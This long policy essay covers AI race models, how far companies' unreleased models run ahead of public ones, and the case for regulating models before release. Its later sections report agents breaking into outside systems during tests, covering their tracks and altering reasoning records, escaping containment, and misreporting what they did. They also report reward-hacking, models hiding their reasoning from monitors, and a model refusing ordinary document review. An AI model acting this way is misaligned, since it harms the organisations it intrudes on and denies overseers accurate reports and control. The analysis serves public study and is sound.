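In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up, but he offered no proof. The US Air Force privately believed it was far behind and hurried to catch up. When the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that credible information might have prevented this build-up. The satellite Sputnik, by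 contrast, was a real and visible advance, and the United States, which had been giving its own satellite programme low priority, launched a satellite within four months.

These cases show that both effects can happen, but not how often. They were chosen to fit the four boxes, and each has other explanations. South Africa, for instance, wasn't clearly racing anyone.

### When rivals can respond to each other

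In both models, each team chooses once, and then the race ends. Real companies watch each other for years and can slow down on the condition that others do too. The models leave out this reason for wanting information about rivals.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their pace of AI development at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low, but can hold each other to a safe pace without government intervention if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

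Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can race for the whole delay before its rival notices. If safety knowledge advances at half the speed of full-speed development and the delay is six months, the cheater gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can maintain a slowdown only if the delay is short enough. They concluded that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But firms may still race even with this transparency, because racing remains a stable outcome however short the delay.

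Armstrong and colleagues studied rivals that can't agree to slow down, so their result shouldn't be applied to rivals that can. When companies can't make such an agreement, learning that the race is close mostly gives them a reason to cut corners. If they have agreed to slow down, or could, each needs to know that the others are keeping to the agreement.

It is less clear whether the prospect of catastrophe encourages restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger encourages restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it does not, because the loss is the same for every player and so cancels out of the decision whether to wait or deploy, however large it is. The disagreement seems to depend on whether a firm that holds back makes disaster less likely, which it doesn't if a rival will build the same dangerous system anyway.

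Some evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which participants who were behind in a race game chose unsafe development more often. Participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of the game. In each round, a company moves forward one step by developing safely, at a cost, or one and a half steps by developing unsafely, which adds to its risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and the company in front wins a prize.

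The first finding fits the worry that competitors who learn a rival is ahead will cut corners. The second suggests that restraint can also be mutual. But a setback in this game hurts only the winner, so the experiment is weak evidence about a race in which a disaster would hurt everyone.

### One winner and a fixed price for safety

In the original model, there is a single winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Several companies now run powerful AI systems at once, so a company in second place can also cause an accident. When Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the model so that the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster, the race became more dangerous. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and the loser is usually the weaker team, which tends to take more risks.

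On the other hand, second place in a commercial race can be profitable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the size of the winner's advantage and treats victory as uncertain. Under some conditions in its model, even a selfish country does better by accepting a moratorium. The winner's advantage has the same role here as enmity in the D/e rule. A leader can take more safety precautions when it has less to lose by coming second.

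A bigger lead may not always help, either. It does under the D/e rule, because the follower gives up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) asked when a trailing state would deploy a technology before learning to control it. When hostility is only moderate, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower deploys the risky technology only if it catches up. But when hostility is high, a larger gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper.

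The model's fixed trade-off between safety and speed is also doubtful. It assumes that half the precautions always give half the protection. If a control method works only when it is complete, a developer who has time for only half of it gains no protection. Devoting more computing power to safety doesn't necessarily slow a company down much, either. Gan simulated a rule that raised every lab's safety work from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The labs responded by taking computing power from customers and raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of the total, which undid part of the benefit. The chance of catastrophe still fell from 75 to 54 percent. The initial 75 percent risk is an assumption from a published scenario, so the direction of the change matters more than the numbers.

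### Adding a regulator

A minimum safety standard changes the two-team result a great deal. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, as before, the leader could choose a safety level of only 0.2 without risking its lead. If a regulator requires at least 0.5 from both teams, the leader can choose almost 0.7, because the follower could beat it only by going below the legal minimum. The chance of disaster then falls from 80 to about 30 percent. The leader ends up safer than the law requires because the rule limits how much safety its rival can give up to catch up.

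A safety standard works only if the regulator can measure safety and has authority over both teams. A developer can show what its model can do by letting people use it or check its results, but proving that the model is safe is much harder. If the follower secretly ignores the standard, the leader is no better off than without it, and is worse off if it trusted it. Rivals in different countries may have no common regulator. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing also tends to promote secrecy, which weakens public debate about the risks.

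A public announcement is not a substitute for verification. In these models, public information is accurate and everyone believes it. A company's own benchmark scores are more reliable than Khrushchev's boast but less reliable than the information in the models, because the company chooses which tests to report and when.

### How far ahead, how it got there, and how to make it safe

These models are mostly about one kind of openness, disclosing how far ahead a team is. Such disclosure doesn't change the lead, and its effect depends on how close the rivals are and what they believed before. OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release was largely a disclosure of this kind, since rivals could see what the model had proved but not how OpenAI had trained it. Even so, showing that something is possible can draw more competitors into a race or make existing ones try harder. Developers could limit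 this effect by reporting their progress confidentially to a government instead of announcing it to rivals.

Publishing how a team got ahead shrinks its lead. If rivals use a published training method to close half of a lead of 0.2, the safety level the leader can maintain at e = 1 falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project had a similar effect. It probably sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

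Publishing how to make systems safe has the opposite effect, because teams then give up less capability for the same level of safety. Suppose a new technique halves this sacrifice for both teams, so that each unit of safety requires giving up only half a unit of capability. The same lead of 0.2 then allows a safety level of 0.4. This supports Bostrom's case for sharing safety techniques. His main condition, that sharing them shouldn't reveal too much else, can be hard to meet when a safety method also makes a model more useful.

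### Bostrom's argument about the leader's lead

Bostrom gives the example of a leader that needs six months to make its new system controllable. Under the D/e rule, a leader with a three-month lead and a fully hostile rival can pause long enough to do half of that work. If publishing its algorithms and code cuts the lead to one month, it can pause long enough to do only a sixth.

Besides allowing a pause, a lead can let a developer use a safer but slower AI. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far enough ahead could use the slower AI for a while, until it found a better method or reached an agreement with other developers. In a close race, a developer that did this would lose its position. Openness also brings more developers near the front, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

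Gan came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model, three labs racing in secret take 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose together and take 69 months. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 6 percent. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain a commercial advantage from speed, and each would bear the full danger its own research added.

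The two arguments differ on whether a lab that shares everything can still win by being careless. Under the D/e rule it can, because equal teams compete only by cutting safety, so perfect sharing leads to no precautions. In Gan's model all the labs advance together, so none can win that way. Gan acknowledged that in practice labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals read the published work too. Each of these restores some of the reward for racing or adds a competitor outside the arrangement. Companies can hardly avoid all three, so Bostrom's argument is probably the better guide to what happens when a single leading developer decides to publish its methods.

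Sharing methods under an agreement is more promising. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries with a follower in return for a promise not to pursue one kind of technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, because each side loses something if it breaks down. But when the rewards of being first are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range. A leader that publishes the same discoveries to everyone gets no promise in return and has less to offer if it later wants one.

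## How far unreleased models run ahead, and who gains

In the race models, each team's lead is a number. In practice, part of a company's lead is models it hasn't released, and outsiders have to estimate how good those are. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The internal-public gap is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best public one. The few available numbers for this gap, most of them about Anthropic, range from a few weeks to a few months.

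### Measuring the gap in time and in capability

The simplest measure of the gap is the time between employees starting to use a model and the public getting it or something equally good. Anthropic's staff had a first version of Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay that argues for small gaps. They had been using it for at least six weeks when the company announced Mythos Preview in April, and the public got the comparable Claude Fable 5 15 weeks after staff first had Mythos. Anthropic then withdrew Fable for a time after the US government placed export controls on it.

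The gap in capability is the internal model's benchmark score minus the public model's. It can be calculated even for a model that the company never releases. A common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score and so stays useful after models master some of them. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes some of its internal benchmarks. AECI scores are therefore not comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) points out in an analysis of Mythos Preview.

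*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) gives the best public estimate of Anthropic's gap. It compares the company's internal and public models for each day from late February to late September 2026 and finds an average gap of about 5 AECI points. Counting Fable as unavailable while Anthropic had withdrawn it raises the average to 5.4, and another variant gives 4.5. The scores come from a chart that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made for a report on how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so any earlier use by a small team doesn't count.

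The gap between internal and public models varies a good deal around its average, because it jumps when employees get a new model and shrinks when the company releases one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates scores of about 161 for Mythos Preview and 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's graph. Opus 4.6 was the company's best public model that March, so the gap may have been close to 8 points if the early version of Mythos was already as good as the version Anthropic announced.

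At other times the gap was much smaller. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) points out that two internal checkpoints on METR's chart have the same dates as public models, and takes each pair to be versions of a single model. The internal versions scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. These pairs probably show how far ahead staff are just after a release, when the gap is smallest. Brinton's average is a better guide to their usual lead.

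### Converting points into months

Converting points into months requires a rate of progress. Anthropic estimated that its models gained 15.5 AECI points a year before Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.8 points a year afterwards. dprkay used a rate of 29 for the recent trend on METR's chart.

| | At 15.5 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time equal to a 5-point gap | About 4 months | About 2 months |
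| Gap that a three-month delay leaves | About 4 points | About 7 points |

The two rows move in opposite directions as progress speeds up. A company needs less time to gain 5 points, but its customers miss more during each month of delay. A company could shorten its delay and still leave customers further behind. If it cut the delay from three months to two while its progress sped up from 15.5 to 29 points a year, the gap would grow from about 4 points to nearly 5.

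A 5-point lead is noticeable in practice. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that the length of software tasks models complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, had been doubling about every three months. If that pace corresponds to a gain of 15.5 points a year, a 5-point lead means tasks about 2.4 times as long. Opus 4.6 managed tasks of about 12 hours, so a model 5 points ahead would manage tasks of about 29 hours.

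All these conversions are rough. Anthropic's estimate of the new rate depends heavily on where the speed-up begins. If it begins with Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5, the rate is 67.4 points a year, and a 5-point lead equals less than a month of progress. That estimate is based on very few models. METR's chart has wide error bars and may use a different version of the index from the one Anthropic used in April. There is no comparable public estimate for Google or OpenAI.

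### What a company gains by using a model first

On 5 September, just after GPT-6 Astra came out, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote that the model had probably been OpenAI's "biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" (quoted in Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). Sottiaux said productivity had jumped so much that the team moved some plans up by six months, from the middle of 2027 to OpenAI's coming developer conference. The post is also an advertisement for Astra, and it concerns some of one team's plans, so it doesn't show that OpenAI as a whole gained six months.

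OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more systematic figures for mid-August, when Astra was still internal. The research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour periods of an AI agent running) for every day a human researcher worked, up from less than 1 before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

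OpenAI's chart shows the median researcher spending about $150 a day in early July. Spending rose sharply late that month, and Willison guessed that this was because employees had just gained access to Astra. If so, they had the model five or six weeks before customers did.

Most of these figures measure effort, so an agent that runs for eight hours and finds nothing still adds a workday to the total. OpenAI acknowledged that research as a whole probably won't speed up by as much as these numbers. It also acknowledged that its computing power had grown, which would allow more experiments anyway. People still set the priorities, and someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

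OpenAI published newer figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at monitoring training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

In an informal poll, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The typical answer among the 130 replies was about four times. The company estimated that this less than doubled its overall rate of progress, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Even that figure overstates the advantage of having the model first, since rivals were using the best public models.

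Suppose a company's internal model makes its research 1.75 times as fast as it would be without AI, while public models make its rivals' research 1.5 times as fast. In a two-month head start, the company does as much research as it would in 3.5 months without AI, and its rivals do 3 months' worth. The company gains half a month, which is useful but hardly decisive.

The gain would be far larger if AI did most of the research. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) illustrates this with a forecast in which the best AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast in June 2028 and 84 times as fast in February 2029. Models three months older would make it roughly 2 times as fast on the first date and 9 times as fast on the second. The insiders' advantage over people with the older models would therefore grow from 1.4 times to about 9 times, though the delay stayed at three months. The dates are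 speculative, and, according to the essay, the figures are probably too high for outsiders who do other kinds of work. But the advantage from a fixed delay grows in any forecast in which the speed of AI research rises at an increasing percentage rate.

Liberty asks whether a private lead grows faster than it leaks away. Three days after Sottiaux's post, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had produced it using a model that OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so a rival that had just got access to Astra was already behind again. OpenAI has also used Astra to program its own chip, and on selected operations the AI's code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. A company can therefore use an internal model to make its computers more productive as well as to design the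 next model.

It isn't clear that such leads have compounded so far. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after it announced Mythos, and Opus 4.7 scored about where the older trend predicted. But Mythos may have arrived too late to help, since training takes months and researchers need time to learn to use a better tool. Access to a model is only part of the advantage. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) points to the more than tenfold difference in spending between OpenAI's typical and heaviest users, and suggests that few people are yet comfortable managing many agents. A rival that organises its work well around a slightly weaker model could make up some of the difference.

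### Why the gap may widen

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that companies have less and less reason to release their best models. He starts with the work a release takes. The company has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, set up secure arrangements with cloud providers, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. All this takes time away from building the next model, which a company in a close race will resent.

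Patel also expects releases to become politically risky. He thinks AI will begin to automate some office jobs from start to finish within a year or two. If every new model then threatens another group of workers, a company may fear that the next release will bring a public backlash or new laws. Using the model privately attracts much less attention.

Meanwhile, the benefit of a release falls. In Patel's view, a company that expects to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) will earn much more by getting there first than by selling a little more of its current models. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. The firm estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10 percent in the first half of the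 year. It also estimates that training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude take up more than 70 percent of Anthropic's computing power.

The 70 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company also has to train the models it sells. The growth in internal use is stronger evidence. Anthropic could use the chips that run Claude for its researchers to serve customers instead, so it apparently finds the research worth more.

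Other pressures also discourage or delay releases. Releasing a model helps rivals copy it through distillation. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to sell, and that people in both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. *Model access for third-parties* expects government reviews to lengthen delays, and considers it more likely than not that AI able to outperform human AI researchers will stay out of general release until the companies have built superintelligence.

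### What pushes companies to release

But companies need money, and they get most of it from customers. OpenAI argues that a more capable model makes more kinds of work worth paying for, so customers spend more. A company that withholds its best model gives up those sales while still paying for the computers its research needs, and it risks losing customers to any competitor that sells something better. Investors also want growth, especially at Anthropic, whose shares have traded publicly since November 2026.

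For this reason, one reader of *Model access for third-parties* doubted that AI companies could keep their revenue growing without releasing better models. Others replied that they might manage it for some time. A company could keep its largest model private and use it to train smaller, cheaper ones for sale. It could also find more customers for the models it already sells, and show the private model to investors confidentially. Mills describes a similar idea, in which companies sell products for business, science and mathematics but keep their most capable models to themselves.

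Customers can't compare a product with a model they have never seen, so competition pushes a company only to release something better than its rivals' public models. That release may be well short of the company's best model. If every leading company holds back to a similar extent, public models can keep improving while the gap between them and unreleased models widens. Companies are forced to release more only if a competitor stops holding back or an open-weight developer catches up.

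The record is too short to show a trend. The public waited 15 weeks for a Mythos-class model and perhaps six for Astra, but different companies made them, and Anthropic had chosen to hold Mythos back. For now, companies probably value revenue enough to keep releasing models. Patel's argument becomes stronger as internal research uses a larger share of computing power, and it would be very strong for a company that could pay for its research without selling access to its models.

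### Power over capabilities that nobody else has

Exclusive use of a model can give a company power over people who aren't its customers, as well as the ordinary business advantage of a head start in selling software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview first to look for flaws in their software. A company with the same model and worse intentions could have broken into systems whose owners had no comparable tool for finding the flaws.

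A company whose AI did the work of thousands of experts could also stop selling that work and compete with its former customers. It could use the same AI to plan its lobbying or to prepare for a dispute with a regulator. The company would need a lead large enough that the other side couldn't respond in time, but it wouldn't need superintelligence.

One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* thought it plausible that the leading developer would limit its best model to a shrinking group of employees, possibly in secret. Today, an executive who wants to do something illegal usually needs help from many people, some of whom may refuse, resign or go to the press. If AI agents can do most of the work and obey whoever controls them, the executive needs far fewer accomplices.

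*Beware delaying public deployment* describes how such control could last. When a company uses an AI to build the next one, the first AI's loyalties influence those of its successor. If a few people have secretly trained the first AI to serve them, its successors may serve them too. By the time the public sees a product, the loyalty has been in place for several generations of models, so checking the product just before release comes too late. The essay makes the same argument about an AI with goals nobody intended. It concludes that governments and companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

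This danger depends on AI that can do nearly all the research by itself. OpenAI's agents couldn't do that in August, when people still chose the directions and often had to intervene. An unreleased model today therefore gives its developer mostly commercial power, with computer security as the main exception. But outsiders would have trouble noticing when that changed, because they couldn't use the model that changed it.

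### Whether more competitors would help

More competitors would make it harder for one company to dominate. If three companies have similar models, each can defend itself against the others, and customers and governments can switch to another supplier. But in Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical models of an AI race, close rivals take fewer precautions, and adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. More competitors also wouldn't give the public access. If all three companies withheld their best models, they would share the power among themselves.

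Releasing models sooner spreads power more widely, but it also helps other developers race. *Beware delaying public deployment* calls this plausibly the biggest downside of early release, because rivals can distil a public model or use it for their own AI research, which leaves the leading developer less time for precautions. The essay still favours release, and suggests that developers could use safeguards to stop customers from doing frontier AI research with the model, as Anthropic has begun to do with Fable.

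Such safeguards would let only the developer use its model for the work that most extends its lead. They also affect people who aren't competing with the developer. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, complained that Fable often refused ordinary work such as reviewing documents.

A company can instead give its internal models to people who don't build frontier AI, such as auditors and independent safety researchers. *Model access for third-parties* recommends this and deliberately leaves trailing developers off its list. This lets more people look for problems without adding another competitor. *Beware delaying public deployment* objects that a limited release loses most of the benefits, because the public still doesn't learn what AI can do. The seriousness of this objection depends on the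 danger. A few independent experts with good access might well catch a company that was training its AI to serve its executives. But they couldn't do much about the public and legislators still judging AI by models several months old. This is one reason Brinton and Patel would make companies release a model before using it to build the next.

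## The case for regulating models before release, and the objections

Companies do most of their formal safety testing shortly before they release a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, compared this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, products that mainly endanger their users. METR argued that powerful AI is different, because a company can endanger the public just by possessing a model or using it internally. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work, and METR wanted the same for developers of powerful AI.

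The argument for regulating unreleased models rests on three premises:

1. A model can cause serious harm before its developer releases it.
2. The developer doesn't bear the full cost of that harm.
3. People outside the company can't see the danger in time to respond.

The case for regulating models before release rests on three claims. Models can be dangerous before they are released, so testing them at release is not enough. Developers don't pay for all the harm they cause, so self-interest alone won't make them as careful as the public would want. And outsiders can't see trouble coming, so they can't protect themselves or ask for a new law in time.

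Suppose an experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of damage to other people, and a $20 million precaution would remove the risk. The expected damage is $50 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But a company that would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion has an expected loss of only $5 million, so it saves money by skipping the precaution.

### Theft and misuse by insiders

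A company can withdraw a product or tell its staff to stop using a model, but thieves can still steal the weights from its computers. For this reason, METR considered training a model much harder to reverse than releasing or using one.

Banning the release of dangerous models doesn't prevent their theft. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that a company may discover that a model is dangerous only through its own tests. By then the model exists and someone can steal it.

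There is fairly little evidence for this route. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders had used its restricted Mythos model through a supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that a small group from a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. The group reportedly kept using it, though not for hacking. Using a model is much less serious than taking its weights, and there seems to be no public case of anyone stealing the weights of an unreleased frontier model. CFG's example of leaked weights is Meta's LLaMA, which spread online in 2023 without Meta's permission.

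METR also worried that a few employees might secretly use a very capable model for ideological or practical reasons. Apollo Research was more concerned that a whole company could build up economic and political power before anyone outside knew what its AI could do.

Neither seems to have happened yet, at least publicly, but some of the conditions exist. Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI told journalists in September that models inside the companies often haven't gone through much safety testing, and that companies haven't always put internal safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

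### Models that exceed their instructions

A model can also do things that nobody at the company wanted. METR warned that AI agents might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters, and that some of this could start during training. Apollo Research focused on scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

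In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing intruded on outside organisations without permission, though these events were less dramatic than the scenarios described above.

| Who was affected | When | What happened | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | July | OpenAI's agents broke in to get the answers to a test | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
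| Three organisations that Anthropic has not named | From April | Claude models got into their systems during hacking tests | 30 July |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | An OpenAI agent retrieved public and non-public files | 23 September |
| US Department of Education and Securities and Exchange Commission | Summer | OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions in collecting or reposting public information | 25 September |
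| A public chatbot | 20 September | An OpenAI agent reached it from a test that should have been offline | 25 September |

The Hugging Face intrusion was the most severe that OpenAI has found. According to OpenAI (2026), it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which the company had never intended to release. A law that applied only at release would never have covered the prototype. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full hacking ability. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, but when it warned the public on 16 July it didn't know whose model was responsible, as Willison noted.

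OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that reached real organisations. The worst run exposed login details and several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access, so they mostly took real systems for part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. An internal research model, the newest of the three involved, stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic blamed operational mistakes more than the models' values.

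In the Australian case, someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information.

OpenAI announced stronger controls on 18 August, after stopping training for two weeks. A month later, another agent escaped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took this as a sign that the new controls were insufficient. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). The automatic shutdown had failed (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

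*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. That figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents aren't known to have harmed anyone. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total.

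These incidents show that models exceed their instructions, but they are much weaker evidence of scheming. OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. More worryingly, Sam Manning, a colleague of Chan's, said the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. An agent that hides what it did is harder to supervise, even if its only goal was a better test score.

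### AI research that outruns safety work

If AI does most of the work of building new models, safety staff may not be able to keep up. Suppose a new model takes four months to study properly and a new generation arrives every twelve months, which leaves the safety team eight months to spare. If automated research shortens the cycle to three months and the study still takes four, the team falls another month behind with every generation.

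Apollo Research described a worse version, in which a company unknowingly gives the research, perhaps including the safety research, to a scheming AI.

In a paper published on 28 September 2026, a team led by Chan warned that AI could soon speed up its own development. The team included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so people who run this research share the concern. They were warning about a future risk, since people were still directing OpenAI's research in August.

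The outcome also depends on how much AI speeds up safety work. If AI cut the four-month study to one month, the team in the example would keep up easily. Early signs are mixed. Companies already use AI to search through far more test records than people could read, but Chan called the tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable".

### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

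OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but news came on 28 September that it had dropped the plan. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within what it was authorised to do and at reporting what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had also expected the model to be much better at working without human help. This is a bad combination because people can correct an agent that oversteps if it admits doing so, but they may never find out if it misreports what it did, especially when they have left it to work alone.

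OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is the best recent evidence that a company will restrain itself even when doing so may hurt its business. It came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argued that no private company should be making such decisions, because the next one may choose differently under the same commercial pressure. He also pointed to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

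A developer that shelves a release still has the model. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The risks of theft, misuse by insiders and unauthorised actions during tests are much the same whether or not customers can buy the model.

Two months later, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Her sources gave two technical reasons. Developers train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people and programs that monitor them.

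Mills's sources were anonymous, so readers can't tell how common these views are or check the tests behind them. The companies' replies were fairly close to the employees' position. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time for more security work.

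### How well the evidence supports each premise

The 2026 incidents give the most support to the premise that outsiders can't see the danger in time. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's review, the two it could reach at first had noticed nothing. The Australian case has the best-documented delay, thanks to emails that the government released to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

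| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 23 September | The prime minister tells the public | 96 |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 96 days, including four weeks after it had recorded the breach. Albanese said that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The government was slow too, since nine days passed between the email and the prime minister's office hearing of it.

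Outsiders sometimes notice an intrusion but can't tell who caused it. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It reported them in late September but couldn't confidently attribute them to OpenAI, according to *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face* (Ortutay, 2026). Much of the public record also depends on what companies choose to publish, so a company that publishes less will look safer in it. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

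It is also well established that harm can happen before release, if "harm" means break-ins, exposed data and a lot of investigative work. Nobody has yet shown harm on the scale METR and Apollo Research feared.

The burden of these incidents fell partly on outsiders and partly on the companies. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate an attack it had done nothing to invite, and the Australian government set up a task force and a review. OpenAI paused training twice and received plenty of bad publicity. The claim that companies would be far too careless about a catastrophe rests on the same reasoning as the bankruptcy example, and the events of 2026 didn't test it.

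The case for security standards and prompt reporting can therefore rest on past events. Restricting the use of AI to build its successors is a proposal that depends much more on forecasts of how fast that research will go and how well safety work will keep up.

### Uncertain harms

A sceptic can accept every fact about the incidents and still doubt that they justify new law. No injuries have been reported. Several incidents happened because a company had removed safeguards for a hacking test and set up the test badly, which suggests that the remedy is better engineering. Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, objected to using the phrase "going rogue" to explain the models' failings, arguing that companies should have set limits on the models. On this view, regulators would be preparing for a catastrophe on the basis of some embarrassing mistakes.

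But an ordinary cause doesn't remove the case for regulation, since governments regulate many products whose makers are merely careless. Fixing a test setup also doesn't help much if the next failure happens elsewhere, as it did in September.

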